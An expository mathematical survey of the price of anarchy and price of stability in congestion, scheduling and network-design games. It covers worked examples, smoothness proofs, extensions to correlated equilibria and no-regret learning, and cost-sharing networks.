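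Suppose a game has two players and three resources, a, b and c. Each user of a or b has a delay of twice the number of users, and each user of c has a delay equal to the number of users. Player 1 chooses between {a} and {b, c}, and player 2 between {b} and {a, c}. If both choose the single resource, each has a delay of 2. If both choose the pair, each has a delay of 2 on a or b and 2 on c, for a total of 4. A player who then switches to the single resource shares it with the other player and still has a delay of 4. Both outcomes are equilibria, with total delays of 4 and 8 across the two players.

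The example for three players, from Christodoulou and Koutsoupias, has six resources, and each user of a resource pays the number of its users.

| Player | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁, g₁ | g₂, h₃, h₂ |
| 2 | h₂, g₂ | g₃, h₁, h₃ |
| 3 | h₃, g₃ | g₁, h₂, h₁ |

If everyone takes the first option, each resource has one user, each player pays 2, and the total is 6. No outcome costs less, since every option includes at least two resources. A player who switches alone shares all three of its new resources and pays 6, so this is an equilibrium.

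If everyone takes the second option, each g has one user and each h has two. Each player has a delay of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the total is 15. If player 1 switches back to {h₁, g₁}, it becomes the third user of h₁ and the second user of g₁, so its delay is still 3 + 2 = 5. By symmetry, no other player gains by switching either, so this is also an equilibrium, and the ratio is 15/6 = 5/2. The same pattern, with the indices running in a circle, gives 5/2 for any larger number of players.

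Awerbuch and colleagues reach a ratio of 5/2 with four drivers on a network of three places, U, V and W. The roads from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V each take one minute per driver using them, and the roads back to U take no time.

| Driver | Trip | Minutes if all go direct | Detour | Minutes if all take detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | U to V | 1 | through W | 3 |
| 2 | U to W | 1 | through V | 3 |
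| 3 | V to W | 1 | through U | 2 |
| 4 | W to V | 1 | through U | 2 |

The totals are 4 and 10. When everyone takes a detour, driver 1's trip takes 2 + 1 = 3 minutes. The direct road from U to V already carries driver 2 and driver 4, who is passing through U, so driver 1 would be the third driver on it and would also need 3 minutes.

 

In each of these games the good outcome is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1 and the players lose only by settling on a worse equilibrium. In some other games with affine costs, even the best equilibrium is worse than the optimum. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) showed in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria of linear congestion games* that the price of stability for the class of games with affine costs is between 1.577 and 1.6.

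The bound of 5/2 requires the fixed part of each cost to be nonnegative. Piliouras and colleagues prove that without this condition the ratio has no upper limit, even with two players and costs that are positive for every possible number of users. In the two-player game above, let a and b cost k − 0.99 for k users, which is 0.01 for one and 1.01 for two, and let c cost k/2. The good equilibrium now costs each player 0.01 and the bad one 1.01, a ratio of 101. A straight line fitted to measured delays can easily have a negative fixed part, so the 5/2 bound may not apply to a cost model estimated from data.

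### How firmly players hold to the worst equilibrium

The players in these bad equilibria have to be indifferent. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that in any game that attains the largest ratio of its class, every player is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the optimum. Their proof uses linear programming, but a short argument shows why. If we remove all actions except those two and one player strictly prefers its equilibrium action, we can add to that action a new resource that only this player uses and that costs less than the difference between the two actions. The equilibrium remains an equilibrium and its total cost rises, while the cost of the optimum stays the same. This raises the ratio, so the original ratio was not the largest.

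A single indifferent player can start a move away from such an equilibrium. In the three-player game, suppose player 3 switches to its first option, where its cost is still 5. Player 1 can then switch and cut its cost from 5 to 3, after which player 2 can switch and cut its cost from 6 to 2. All three are then at the optimum. Hill and colleagues conclude that worst-case equilibria are likely to be rare, and that players may avoid them by randomising among actions with equally low costs.

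This is convincing for the exact maximum but less so for ratios just below it. If each g in the three-player game costs 10 per cent more, each player pays 5.1 in the bad equilibrium and would pay 5.2 after switching alone, so nobody is indifferent any more. Each player pays 2.1 at the optimum, so the ratio is still 2.43.

If players strongly prefer an equilibrium to switching alone, that equilibrium cannot be very inefficient. Let S be the extra cost each player would incur by switching alone to its action in the social optimum, summed over all players and divided by the total cost of the equilibrium. For affine costs, an earlier bound that Hill and colleagues build on implies that the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost is at most 5/(2 + 3S), and the altered three-player game attains this bound. The ratio is therefore at most 2.17 when S is 0.1 and at most 1.43 when S is 0.5. Hill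 and colleagues also compute such bounds for games with tolls. For eight players and cubic costs, the bound falls as S rises under every toll they tried.

### Drivers with the same origin and destination

The players in the examples so far have different options. When all players have the same ones, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias found that the ratio for n players is at most (5n − 2)/(2n + 1). That is 1.6 for two players, 1.86 for three and 2.29 for ten, and it approaches 5/2 as n grows. Their matching example was not a road network, and for more than a decade nobody knew whether drivers who share an origin and a destination could do as badly. Correa, de Jong and colleagues (2019), in *The Inefficiency of Nash and Subgame Perfect Equilibria for Network Routing*, settled the question with a network for every n that attains the bound. (They also studied drivers who choose one after another,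 which a later section covers.)

For three drivers, their network has three separate routes of five roads each. The first and last roads of a route cost each user twice the number of users, and the three in between cost each user the number of users. If each driver takes a different route, each has a cost of 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 7. Free links lead from the end of each second road back to the start of the second road on the next route, and similar links connect the fourth roads. In the bad equilibrium, each driver starts on a different route and takes a link after the second road and another after the fourth. Each driver then uses two second roads and two fourth roads, sharing each with one other driver, for a cost of 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 13. A driver who instead stayed on the starting route would share its last four roads with others and have a cost of 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 4, which is also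 13.

A common origin and destination therefore helps little once there are many drivers. Hao and Michini reach a similar conclusion for polynomial delays in *Inefficiency of pure Nash equilibria in network congestion games* (2023). A simple layout helps more. On parallel links with linear delays the ratio is only 4/3, according to earlier work that *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths* (2008) reviews, and with polynomial delays of degree d it is at most d + 1. The layout of the network therefore makes a large difference with finitely many drivers, whereas two parallel roads were already the worst case with infinitely many.

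### Steeper delays and players of unequal size

If costs are polynomials of degree d with no negative coefficients, the price of anarchy grows roughly like d^d. Awerbuch and colleagues prove an upper bound of order 2^d · d^(d+1) and a lower bound of order d^(d/2). Christodoulou and Koutsoupias narrow this to d^(d(1 − o(1))), where o(1) is a term that tends to zero as d increases. With infinitely many drivers, the price of anarchy grows only like about d/log d.

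A grid that Christodoulou and Koutsoupias use shows that much more can be lost with a finite number of players. Nine resources are arranged in three rows and three columns, and a resource with k users costs each of them k⁴. Each of three players, numbered i = 1, 2, 3, can take row i or all six resources outside column i. If the players take their rows, each pays 3. If they all take the second option, every resource has two users, so each player pays 6 × 2⁴ = 96. A player who switches to its row becomes the third user of one resource and the second user of two others, and pays 81 + 16 + 16 = 113. The second outcome is therefore also an equilibrium, and it costs 32 times the optimum, whereas the limit for degree 4 with infinitely many drivers was 2.15.

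The player stays because its own arrival would raise the delay on one resource from 16 to 81. A driver too small to affect congestion would switch, because three resources at 16 each total 48, compared with the 96 it faces now. Steeply rising delays thus keep large players in bad equilibria, because each player must count the delay its own switch would add. With infinitely many drivers, the total delay at equilibrium never exceeds that of the best routing of twice the traffic. Awerbuch and colleagues use their lower bound to show that, with large players, no fixed multiple of the traffic gives such a guarantee for all polynomial delays.

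The worst-case loss is somewhat larger when players differ in size. If players add different amounts of traffic and the social cost weights each player's delay by that amount, the ratio for affine delays rises from 2.5 to (3 + √5)/2, or about 2.618. Awerbuch and colleagues reach this ratio on their three-place network by giving drivers 1 and 2 each 1.618 units of traffic and the other two drivers 1 unit each. The total weighted delay is then 7.24 on the direct routes and 18.94 on the detours. *Exact Price of Anarchy for Weighted Congestion Games with Two Players* (2022) reports that some of the worst cases arise when the two players differ only slightly in size.

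### When the worst-off player counts

An equilibrium can be much worse for one player even when the total travel time is only slightly higher. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias describe a road with k stages. One driver travels the whole way, and each stage also has k − 1 local drivers who cross only that stage. Every stage has a short road, which takes as many minutes as it has drivers, and k − 1 long roads, which take k minutes for a single driver. If the local drivers use separate long roads and leave the short ones to the through driver, everyone needs k minutes. But everyone using the short roads is an equilibrium. The local drivers still need k minutes each, while the through driver needs k minutes at every stage, or k² in all.

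With ten stages and 91 drivers, total time rises from 910 to 1,000 minutes, while the longest trip rises from 10 minutes to 100. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias prove that, for affine costs, the ratio for the worst-off player grows in proportion to the square root of the number of players, but stays below 5/2 if all players have the same options.

In the parallel-links model of Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, jobs of various sizes each choose one of m machines. Each job's cost is the total load on its machine, and the social cost is the load on the busiest machine. If the machines are identical and the jobs don't randomise, the price of anarchy is at most 2 − 2/(m + 1).

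To see why, let L be the largest load in an equilibrium. If the busiest machine has only one job, the equilibrium is optimal. Otherwise, its smallest job has size at most L/2. Moving that job to another machine would not lower the load it faces, so every other machine must have a load of at least L/2. The total size of the jobs is then at least L + (m − 1)L/2 = (m + 1)L/2, and even an equal division puts at least (m + 1)L/(2m) on each machine. The ratio is therefore at most 2m/(m + 1), which equals 2 − 2/(m + 1). Two machines with jobs of sizes 2, 2, 1 and 1 attain this bound. Putting both large jobs on one machine and both small jobs on the other is an equilibrium with a largest load of 4, while the optimum is 3.

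### Why randomising makes the busiest machine worse

This limit of 2 no longer holds when players randomise, as in the earlier scheduling game with m equal jobs and m identical machines. When four jobs each choose one of four machines at random, the expected largest load is 2.125, above the limit of 1.6 for pure equilibria. The chance that a particular machine gets k jobs is roughly 1/k!, so the largest load among m machines is about the k at which k! reaches m, which grows like log m/log log m.

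This growth is due to the choice of objective. Each job's expected cost stays below 2, and in congestion games with affine costs and equal players, randomising does not raise the bound of 5/2 on total cost, for reasons given in the next section.

Differences in speed make even pure equilibria worse. Milosavljevic (2004), in *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy in the KP Model*, explains a construction by Czumaj and Vöcking (2002), in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*, that arranges machines in groups. A small version has 16 machines, where load means processing time:

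| Machines in group | Speed | Jobs per machine | Size of each job | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 3 |

No job gains by moving. For example, a job on the fastest machine would finish after 4 units of time instead of 3 if it moved to the next slower kind, because it would take 2 units there on top of the 2 already assigned. But if every job moved down one group, each would have a machine to itself and finish after 2. Each further group raises the largest load by 1, while the optimum stays at 2 or less. The number of machines grows like a factorial, so a ratio of 5 requires almost ten million machines. As a function of the number of machines m, the ratio again grows like log m/log log m, this time without randomising.

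The two effects can reinforce each other. If the largest expected load in an equilibrium is c times the optimum, the expected largest load is at most of order log m/log((log m)/c) times the optimum. With identical machines, c is below 2, so the bound is of order log m/log log m. With different speeds, c can be as large as order log m/log log m, and the bound becomes log m/log log log m. Czumaj and Vöcking proved that the price of anarchy for machines of different speeds grows at exactly this rate. They showed that the rate is reached by adding a little randomisation to the pure equilibrium in their construction.

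## One inequality that bounds many kinds of equilibrium

The bound of 5/2 for congestion games with affine costs still holds when players randomise, because its proof assumes very little about the equilibrium. The same proof also covers players who never reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden turned the argument into a general method in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015; conference version 2009).

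### The smoothness inequality

Let Cᵢ(s) be player i's cost when the players choose the combination of strategies s, and let the social cost C(s) be the sum over all players. Take any second combination t. Suppose each player considers switching alone from its strategy in s to its strategy in t, while everyone else stays with s. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if the players' costs after these separate switches satisfy

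Σᵢ Cᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(t) + μ · C(s)

for every pair of combinations s and t, with λ > 0 and μ < 1. The left side is not the cost of any single outcome, since each term comes from a different switch. With small λ and μ, the inequality limits how much the players in s can harm someone who arrives with a strategy from t.

Now let s be a pure equilibrium and t the social optimum. Then

(1) C(s) = Σᵢ Cᵢ(s), by the definition of social cost,

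(2) Σᵢ Cᵢ(s) ≤ Σᵢ Cᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ), because no player gains by switching alone,

(3) Σᵢ Cᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≤ λ · C(t) + μ · C(s), by smoothness.

Together these give (1 − μ) · C(s) ≤ λ · C(t), so the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ).

Only line 2 uses the equilibrium condition. It applies the condition once per player, with the player's own strategy in the optimum as the only alternative. Line 3 holds whether or not s is an equilibrium. The short proof of the 4/3 bound for road traffic has the same form, with the variational inequality as line 2 and with λ = 1 and μ = 1/4.

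### The proof of 5/2

Consider one resource that costs each of its k users ak + b, and suppose it has x users in s and y users in t. Of the separate switches, y lead to this resource, and each player who switches finds at most x + 1 users there, itself included. The resource therefore adds at most y(a(x + 1) + b) to the left side of the smoothness inequality. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias bounded this with the fact that

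y(x + 1) ≤ (5/3)y² + (1/3)x² for all non-negative integers x and y.

We can check the inequality by multiplying it by 3 and moving everything to one side, which gives x² − 3xy + 5y² − 3y ≥ 0. If y = 0, the left side is x², which is never negative. If y = 1, it is (x − 1)(x − 2), which is negative only when x is strictly between 1 and 2, where there are no integers. If y is 2 or more, its discriminant as a quadratic in x is 12y − 11y², which is negative, so the left side is positive.

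Multiplying the inequality by a and adding the fixed part b gives

y(a(x + 1) + b) ≤ (5/3) · y(ay + b) + (1/3) · x(ax + b).

The two terms on the right are 5/3 of the resource's total cost in t and 1/3 of its total cost in s. Summing over all resources shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so its price of anarchy is at most (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2.

In the three-player game with a ratio of 15/6, every step of this proof holds with equality. Every resource in that game has y = 1 and x equal to 1 or 2, so (x − 1)(x − 2) is zero.

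The three lines also work with a weaker equilibrium condition. If players stay put unless switching would cut their cost by more than a factor of 1 + ε, the bound for affine costs becomes 5(1 + ε)/(2 − ε) when ε < 2. For ε = 0.1 this is 2.89. With affine costs, an equilibrium also costs no more than the optimum for twice as many players. To show this, let t be the best outcome when there are two copies of every player. Applying line 2 twice to each original player gives 2C(s) ≤ (5/3)C(t) + (1/3)C(s), so C(s) ≤ C(t).

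### From pure equilibria to coarse correlated ones

Suppose that a mediator draws s at random from a coarse correlated equilibrium. By definition, no player gains by switching in advance to one fixed action, and its strategy in the optimum is such an action. So

E[Cᵢ(s)] ≤ E[Cᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] for every player i,

where E stands for the average over the mediator's draws. This replaces line 2. Lines 1 and 3 hold for every s the mediator might draw, so they also hold on average, and the expected social cost is at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum. Since mixed and correlated equilibria are also coarse correlated, the same bound covers them. Roughgarden calls this result the extension theorem.

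The proof needs tᵢ to be the same for every s the mediator might draw, so that a player who must commit before the draw can still choose it. If the proof used each player's best reply to s, the coarse correlated condition would not be enough, because a player cannot choose a reply to a draw they have not seen.

An example from the same paper has all four kinds of equilibrium. Four players each choose one of six resources, numbered 0 to 5, and each player's cost is the number of players on the resource they chose.

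| Kind of equilibrium | Play | Expected cost per player |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Each player has its own resource | 1 |
| Mixed | Each player picks a resource at random | 1.5 |
| Correlated | A mediator picks three resources at random, puts two players on one of them and one on each of the others | 1.5 |
| Coarse correlated | The same, but the three resources are always 0, 2 and 4 or 1, 3 and 5 | 1.5 |

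The last arrangement is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to use resource 2 knows that resource 3 is empty and would rather go there. A player who must commit beforehand doesn't know which set is in use and expects a cost of 1.5 on any resource. The price of anarchy of this game therefore rises from 1 to 1.5 once players may randomise. This is within the general bound of 5/2, and it can't go higher under any of these notions, because the other three players always leave some resource with an average of at most half a player on it.

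### Players who learn

A bound on equilibria is of little use if players never reach one, and there are good reasons to doubt they will. Some games have no pure equilibrium. Finding a mixed one is computationally intractable in the worst case, even with two players, as *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains, so a simple learning process cannot be expected to find one quickly. *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy* (Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2007) adds that a player in a mixed equilibrium has no immediate reason to keep to the required probabilities, because all the actions it randomises over are equally good.

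They assume instead that players repeat the game and have little regret. A player's regret is its average cost per round minus what the best single action would have cost on average, given what the others did in each round. In no-regret learning, regret tends to zero or below. Simple algorithms achieve this against any opponents. One kind keeps a weight for each action, reduces the weights of actions that turn out costly, and picks actions at random in proportion to their weights. Some versions need to know only the cost of the action the player chose in each round.

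The efficiency bound again follows from the three lines, now averaged over rounds. Line 2 can fail by at most the players' total regret per round, R, so

average social cost ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · C(t) + R/(1 − μ).

With affine costs, this is 5/2 times the optimum plus 1.5R, and the second term goes to zero as the players learn. The players don't need to compute an equilibrium or know each other's costs.

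The bound does not require play to settle down either. If the four players in the last example cycle through all the outcomes of the coarse correlated equilibrium, they have zero regret, although no single round is a Nash equilibrium. Over many rounds, players have no regret exactly when the frequencies of their joint choices form a coarse correlated equilibrium, so the bounds for coarse correlated equilibria and for learning are essentially the same theorem. The bound applies to the average over all rounds, and single rounds can be much worse.

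Blum and colleagues called the worst ratio under such play the "price of total anarchy". They found that it matches the ordinary price of anarchy in several classes of games, but not when the social cost is the load on the busiest of n identical machines. In that case it grows at least in proportion to √n, much faster than in any Nash equilibrium. Suppose 91 equal jobs use 91 machines, and in each round ten random jobs all land on one random machine while the rest have a machine each. Each job faces a load of 10 with probability 10/91 and a load of 1 otherwise, an average of 1.99. It would face the same average load if it stayed on one fixed machine, so no job has any regret. Yet the largest load is 10 in every round, while the optimum is 1. The average load per job is still below twice the optimum.

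### Why nothing is lost in congestion games

For congestion games as a class, a smoothness proof bounds the price of anarchy for pure equilibria as tightly as a more specialised proof could, even though it also covers many other kinds of play. Roughgarden proves that for any set of permitted cost functions that are non-negative and never fall as use rises, the best smoothness bound equals the worst price of anarchy over pure equilibria.

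For a set of cost functions c, the method needs constants that satisfy

c(x + 1) · y ≤ λ · c(y) · y + μ · c(x) · x

for every c in the set and all whole numbers x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1. Each choice of c, x and y excludes some pairs (λ, μ). When a resource costs each user the number of its users, the restrictions that matter are λ + μ ≥ 2, from x = y = 1, and λ + 4μ ≥ 3, from x = 2 and y = 1. The bound λ/(1 − μ) is smallest where both hold with equality, at λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3.

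The same two restrictions can be used to build a game that attains the bound. One group of resources should have one user in both the equilibrium and the optimum, and another should have two users in the equilibrium and one in the optimum. Arranging each group in a circle and giving every player a stretch of each circle produces the three-player game with ratio 5/2. Roughgarden's proof generalises this construction to other cost functions.

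If every cost is a multiple of k², for example, the restrictions that matter are λ + 8μ ≥ 9 and λ + 27μ ≥ 16. Both hold with equality at λ = 115/19 and μ = 7/19, so the price of anarchy is 115/12, or about 9.58. With infinitely many drivers and delays of degree 2, it was at most 1.63.

The bound is tight for the class of games as a whole, but it may not be tight for a particular game. In the game with six resources, pure equilibria have the optimal cost, while the other kinds can cost up to 1.5 times the optimum.

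### A guaranteed half of the optimum

When players maximise payoffs uᵢ and W is social welfare, the smoothness inequality becomes

Σᵢ uᵢ(tᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ λ · W(t) − μ · W(s).

If the payoffs never add up to more than W, the same three-line argument shows that equilibrium welfare is at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum.

The best-known application is to valid utility games, which Adrian Vetta introduced in 2002. In one example, firms choose where to build facilities. Welfare depends on which facilities exist and has diminishing returns, so a facility adds less when more of the others are already there. Each player's payoff must be at least the amount by which welfare would fall if that player withdrew, and the payoffs must not add up to more than welfare. Any remaining welfare can go to customers.

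Suppose also that extra facilities never reduce welfare. The proof of smoothness starts with all the facilities in s and adds those in t, one player at a time. If player i alone switches to tᵢ, its payoff is at least the welfare that tᵢ adds to the other players' facilities in s. By diminishing returns, this is at least the welfare that tᵢ adds in the step-by-step process, when more facilities already exist. Together, these additions take welfare from W(s) to at least W(t), so the payoffs after switching total at least W(t) − W(s). The game is therefore (1, 1)-smooth, so every coarse correlated equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare.

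No guarantee better than one half holds for the whole class. Suppose ten firms choose among ten markets, one worth 10 and the others worth 1 each, and firms in the same market share its value equally. One firm can serve only the large market, and each of the others can choose between it and a small market of its own. If all ten choose the large market, each earns 1 and none gains by leaving. Welfare is then 10, compared with 19 if every market had a firm, so the price of anarchy is 1.9. It approaches 2 as the number of firms and the value of the large market grow together. The best pure equilibrium has one firm in a small market and a welfare of 11. The optimum is therefore about 1.73 times the best equilibrium, which is 1.1 times the worst. Most of the loss comes from incentives, because firms can earn a share of the large market's value without adding to it.

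*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) applies the method to a game in which players choose among technologies for ranking candidates. This game is also (1, 1)-smooth under an assumption about the errors in the rankings.

Blum and colleagues show that the guarantee for valid utility games still holds when some players behave arbitrarily. Welfare is then at least half of what the regret-minimising players could achieve on their own. The guarantee does not extend to players who take turns choosing a best reply to the others' current choices. Mirrokni and Vetta found valid utility games with k players in which such play reaches only outcomes worth 1/k of the optimum. Blum and colleagues point out that the players in a related example have high regret, because they earn almost nothing on average although each could secure a payoff of 1 in every round.

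### When the game itself changes

The best fixed action is a weak standard if conditions change. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (Crippa, Gur and Light, 2025) gives an example with two sellers who can each charge 1 or 2. In the first half of the season, the high price earns more whatever the rival does. Customers then become more sensitive to price, and the low price earns more. In simulations with a standard no-regret algorithm, the sellers learned to charge the high price but did not converge to the low one in the second half. With an algorithm designed to do as well as the best plan that changes price once, they converged to the equilibrium of each half.

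More generally, Crippa and colleagues compare each player with the best sequence of actions in hindsight that changes at most C times, where C grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the game stays the same, this stricter standard doesn't improve the worst case, which is still that of the coarse correlated equilibria. If the game changes but is (λ, μ)-smooth in every round, the players obtain in the long run at least a share of

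β · λ/(1 + μ)

of the optimal welfare. Here β is the share a planner could achieve if each player could change its action only C times. For valid utility games, β = 0.8 gives a guarantee of 40 per cent. Once C is at least the number of times the game changes, β is 1 and the guarantee is the full half.

A better guarantee does not always mean a better outcome. In the second half of the pricing example, both sellers would earn about 0.77 per potential customer if they kept the high price, but they earn only 0.47 at the new equilibrium. Faster adaptation therefore lowers their combined revenue, though it benefits customers.

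### Games and questions the method does not cover

Some games are not smooth for any constants. In many models of network formation, each player pays for its own links, and every player's cost is infinite if the network is disconnected. If one player switches to its links from the optimum while the others keep their equilibrium links, the network may well become disconnected, which makes the left side of the smoothness inequality infinite. Bounds on pure equilibria still exist for such games, but their proofs use switches that depend on what the other players are doing.

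In other games, the method gives a valid bound, but one that is higher than the pure price of anarchy. For parallel links with affine costs, the pure price of anarchy is 4/3, but no smoothness proof can establish that bound. Such a proof would also apply to mixed equilibria, and the ratio is 3/2 when two equal jobs choose between two identical machines at random.

The bound can be too high even for coarse correlated equilibria. Nadav and Roughgarden prove in *The Limits of Smoothness* that the best smoothness bound for a game is the worst ratio over a wider set of outcomes, in which players' regrets about not playing their part of the optimum need only add up to zero or less. One player's large regret can therefore be offset by another's negative regret. In a variant of their example, a large job costs 2 on machine A or 2.5 on machine B, and a small job costs 1 on either. If they share a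 machine, each costs 3 on A or 100 on B. The optimum puts the large job on A and the small one on B, for a total of 3. Suppose play alternates between putting both jobs on B and putting the large job on B and the small one on A. The large job would save almost 49 per round by always using A, but the small job would lose even more by always using B. The regrets therefore add up to less than zero, and the average total is 101.75, so no smoothness bound for this game can be below 33.9. Yet if neither job has any regret, the average total is at most twice the optimum. Nadav and Roughgarden obtain sharper bounds by giving each player's condition its own weight. In games where all players are interchangeable, the best smoothness bound already matches the worst coarse correlated equilibrium.

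The original method also requires that the players' costs add up to at least the social cost. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) removes this condition with a generalised inequality, which gives bounds at least as good wherever both versions apply. This helps, for example, with tolls, which drivers count as a cost but a planner may not. Roughgarden (2014) shows in *The Price of Anarchy in Games of Incomplete Information* that smoothness bounds carry over to games where players do not know one another's payoffs if their private information is independent, but not in general if it is correlated.

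Players may not come near the worst case in practice. Piliouras and colleagues argue that the equilibria that make these bounds tight are dynamically unstable. Smoothness also shows only that the price of stability cannot exceed the same bound. Line 2 holds for every equilibrium, and Roughgarden sees no general way to use the fact that s is the best one. Most proofs about the best equilibrium instead start from the outcome that minimises the potential function, which is an equilibrium but not necessarily the best.

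## The best equilibrium, and networks that players build together

To bound the price of stability (PoS), it is enough to find one good equilibrium. If a game has a potential function, the natural candidate is the outcome m with the lowest potential, which is always an equilibrium. Suppose that the potential Φ of every outcome lies between A times and B times its social cost C. With o for the social optimum,

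A · C(m) ≤ Φ(m) ≤ Φ(o) ≤ B · C(o),

so m, and therefore the best equilibrium, costs at most B/A times the optimum. According to *The Price of Stability of Weighted Congestion Games* (2018), this is the only general technique known for bounding the PoS from above, and in several classes of games it gives the exact value.

### Splitting the price of a link

Anshelevich and colleagues used this method for networks that players pay for together. Each of n players needs a route between two points. Each link has a fixed price, split equally among the players who use it. The social cost is the total price of all links in use. An extra user makes a link cheaper for the others, unlike an extra driver on a congested road, who slows the others down.

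If k players use a link of price c, the first to join would have paid c, the second c/2, and so on up to c/k. The link therefore adds c · Hₖ to the potential, where Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k is the k-th harmonic number, roughly ln k + 0.58. Every link in use has between 1 and n users, so the potential lies between the total cost C and Hₙ · C, and the PoS is at most Hₙ.

The worst equilibrium can be far more expensive. Suppose n players all want to connect the same two points and can share a link priced 1 + ε, for small ε > 0, or a link priced n. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1, and no one gains by switching alone because that player would pay 1 + ε. This equilibrium costs n, so the price of anarchy (PoA) is n/(1 + ε). The PoA can't exceed n in any such game, because no player in equilibrium pays more than the full price of its route in the optimum. Sharing the cheap link is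 also an equilibrium and is optimal, so the PoS is 1.

In another example, n players can split the price of a shared link, 1 + ε, equally. Each also has a private link, priced at 1 for player 1, 1/2 for player 2, and so on down to 1/n for player n. The total is lowest when everyone shares. With four players and ε = 0.04, each would then pay 0.26. Player 4 leaves for its private link at 0.25, which saves it 0.01 but raises the total by 0.25. The other three now pay 0.347 each, so player 3 leaves for its link at 0.333. Player 2 leaves next, and then player 1, who would otherwise pay 1.04 alone.

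Whenever k players share the link, at least one of them has a private link priced 1/k or less, and that player would rather use it than pay (1 + ε)/k. So in the only equilibrium, every player uses a private link, and the total cost is Hₙ. Because no better equilibrium exists, this loss comes entirely from incentives, and no upper bound below Hₙ can hold for this class of games.

| Players | Worst equilibrium, links priced 1 + ε and n | Only equilibrium, shared link against private links |
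|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 14.39 |

(The optimum costs 1 + ε in both examples.)

The bound Hₙ still holds if links have capacity limits, but it fails if players pay in proportion to the traffic they send. Games with proportional payments need not have a potential function, and Anshelevich and colleagues describe one whose price of stability grows in proportion to the number of players.

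### Two-way links

The example with private links works only if links are one-way. In its network, the shared link runs from a common source to a junction, and a free link runs from the junction to each player's destination. If traffic could use the free links in both directions, everybody could take player n's private link, and the other players could then return to the junction and continue to their own destinations. These routes would be both an equilibrium and the optimum, with a total cost of 1/n.

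For two-way, or undirected, networks the largest possible PoS is still unknown.

| Undirected network | Worst known example | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Any endpoints | about 2.25 | about ln n − 0.12 for large n |
| One endpoint common to all players | 1.862 | order log n/log log n |
| One common endpoint and a player at every node | 1.818 | a constant |

*An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani, 2014) proves the general upper bound. It replaces Hₙ with roughly the harmonic number of n/2, which lowers the bound by ln 2, or about 0.69, a small gain compared with the distance to 2.25. *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2008) gives the bound for a common endpoint, and *The price of stability for undirected broadcast network design* (Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli, 2020) proves the constant bound for networks with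 a player at every node.

*On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games* (Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi, 2016) extends the constant bound to networks where no two nodes without players are directly linked. Both proofs start from the optimal network and choose the order in which players switch. When one player adds a new link of price p, a neighbour can reach that player through the optimal network and share the new link for p/2. If the detour is short and the two players had similar costs before, the neighbour gains by doing this and abandons any new link of its own. New links of similar price therefore end up far apart, and their total price stays within a constant factor of the optimal network's.

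Nobody has extended this argument to all networks with a common endpoint. Freeman and colleagues report that Kawase and Makino showed the simple potential argument cannot give a constant bound, even with a player at every node. This is not evidence that the PoS is large, however, and the PoS is small even in the worst known examples.

### Affine congestion games

If costs are affine, the potential of an outcome lies between half its social cost and its full social cost. The potential argument therefore shows that the PoS is at most 2, as *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (2008) points out. The exact value is 1 + 1/√3, or about 1.58, compared with a PoA of 5/2.

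The bound of 2 uses the low potential of m but not the fact that m is an equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, combined the two. Suppose each user of a resource pays the number of its users, and let x be the number of users in m and y the number in the optimum o. Twice the potential of the resource in m is x² + x. Summing over all resources,

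Σ(x² + x) ≤ Σ(y² + y), because m has the lowest potential, and

Σx² ≤ Σy(x + 1), because no player gains by switching to its action in o.

Adding the two gives

2Σx² ≤ Σ(y² + xy + 2y − x).

For non-negative integers, xy + 2y − x is at most x²/8 + 2y². So 2C(m) ≤ 3C(o) + C(m)/8, and C(m) is at most 8/5 of the optimum. The same proof works for other affine costs. Multiplying the first inequality by √3/2 before adding lowers the bound from 8/5 to 1 + 1/√3.

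A four-player version of a construction in the same paper shows how even the best equilibrium can be inefficient. There are four common resources, and the cost of each to every user equals its number of users. Each player also has a private resource with a cost of 5.1. Player i can use its private resource together with common resource i, or it can use the other three common resources. If all four use their private resources, each has a cost of 6.1, which is optimal. But whatever the others do, a player's cost is 0.1 lower with the three common resources. In the only equilibrium, all four players therefore choose this option and have a cost of 9 each, which is 1.48 times the optimum. With more players and larger sets of resources, the ratio approaches 1.577.

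Unlike in the three-player game with a ratio of 5/2, no announcement or advice would help here, because each player has one action that is best whatever the others do.

The same can happen when the social cost is the cost to the worst-off player. In the earlier example with ten stages and 91 drivers, one driver could need 100 minutes even though it was possible for everyone to need at most 10. If the long roads take 10.1 minutes instead of 10, every driver prefers the short roads whatever the others do, so the bad outcome is the only equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias show that, for this objective, the PoS grows like the square root of the number of players, as the PoA does.

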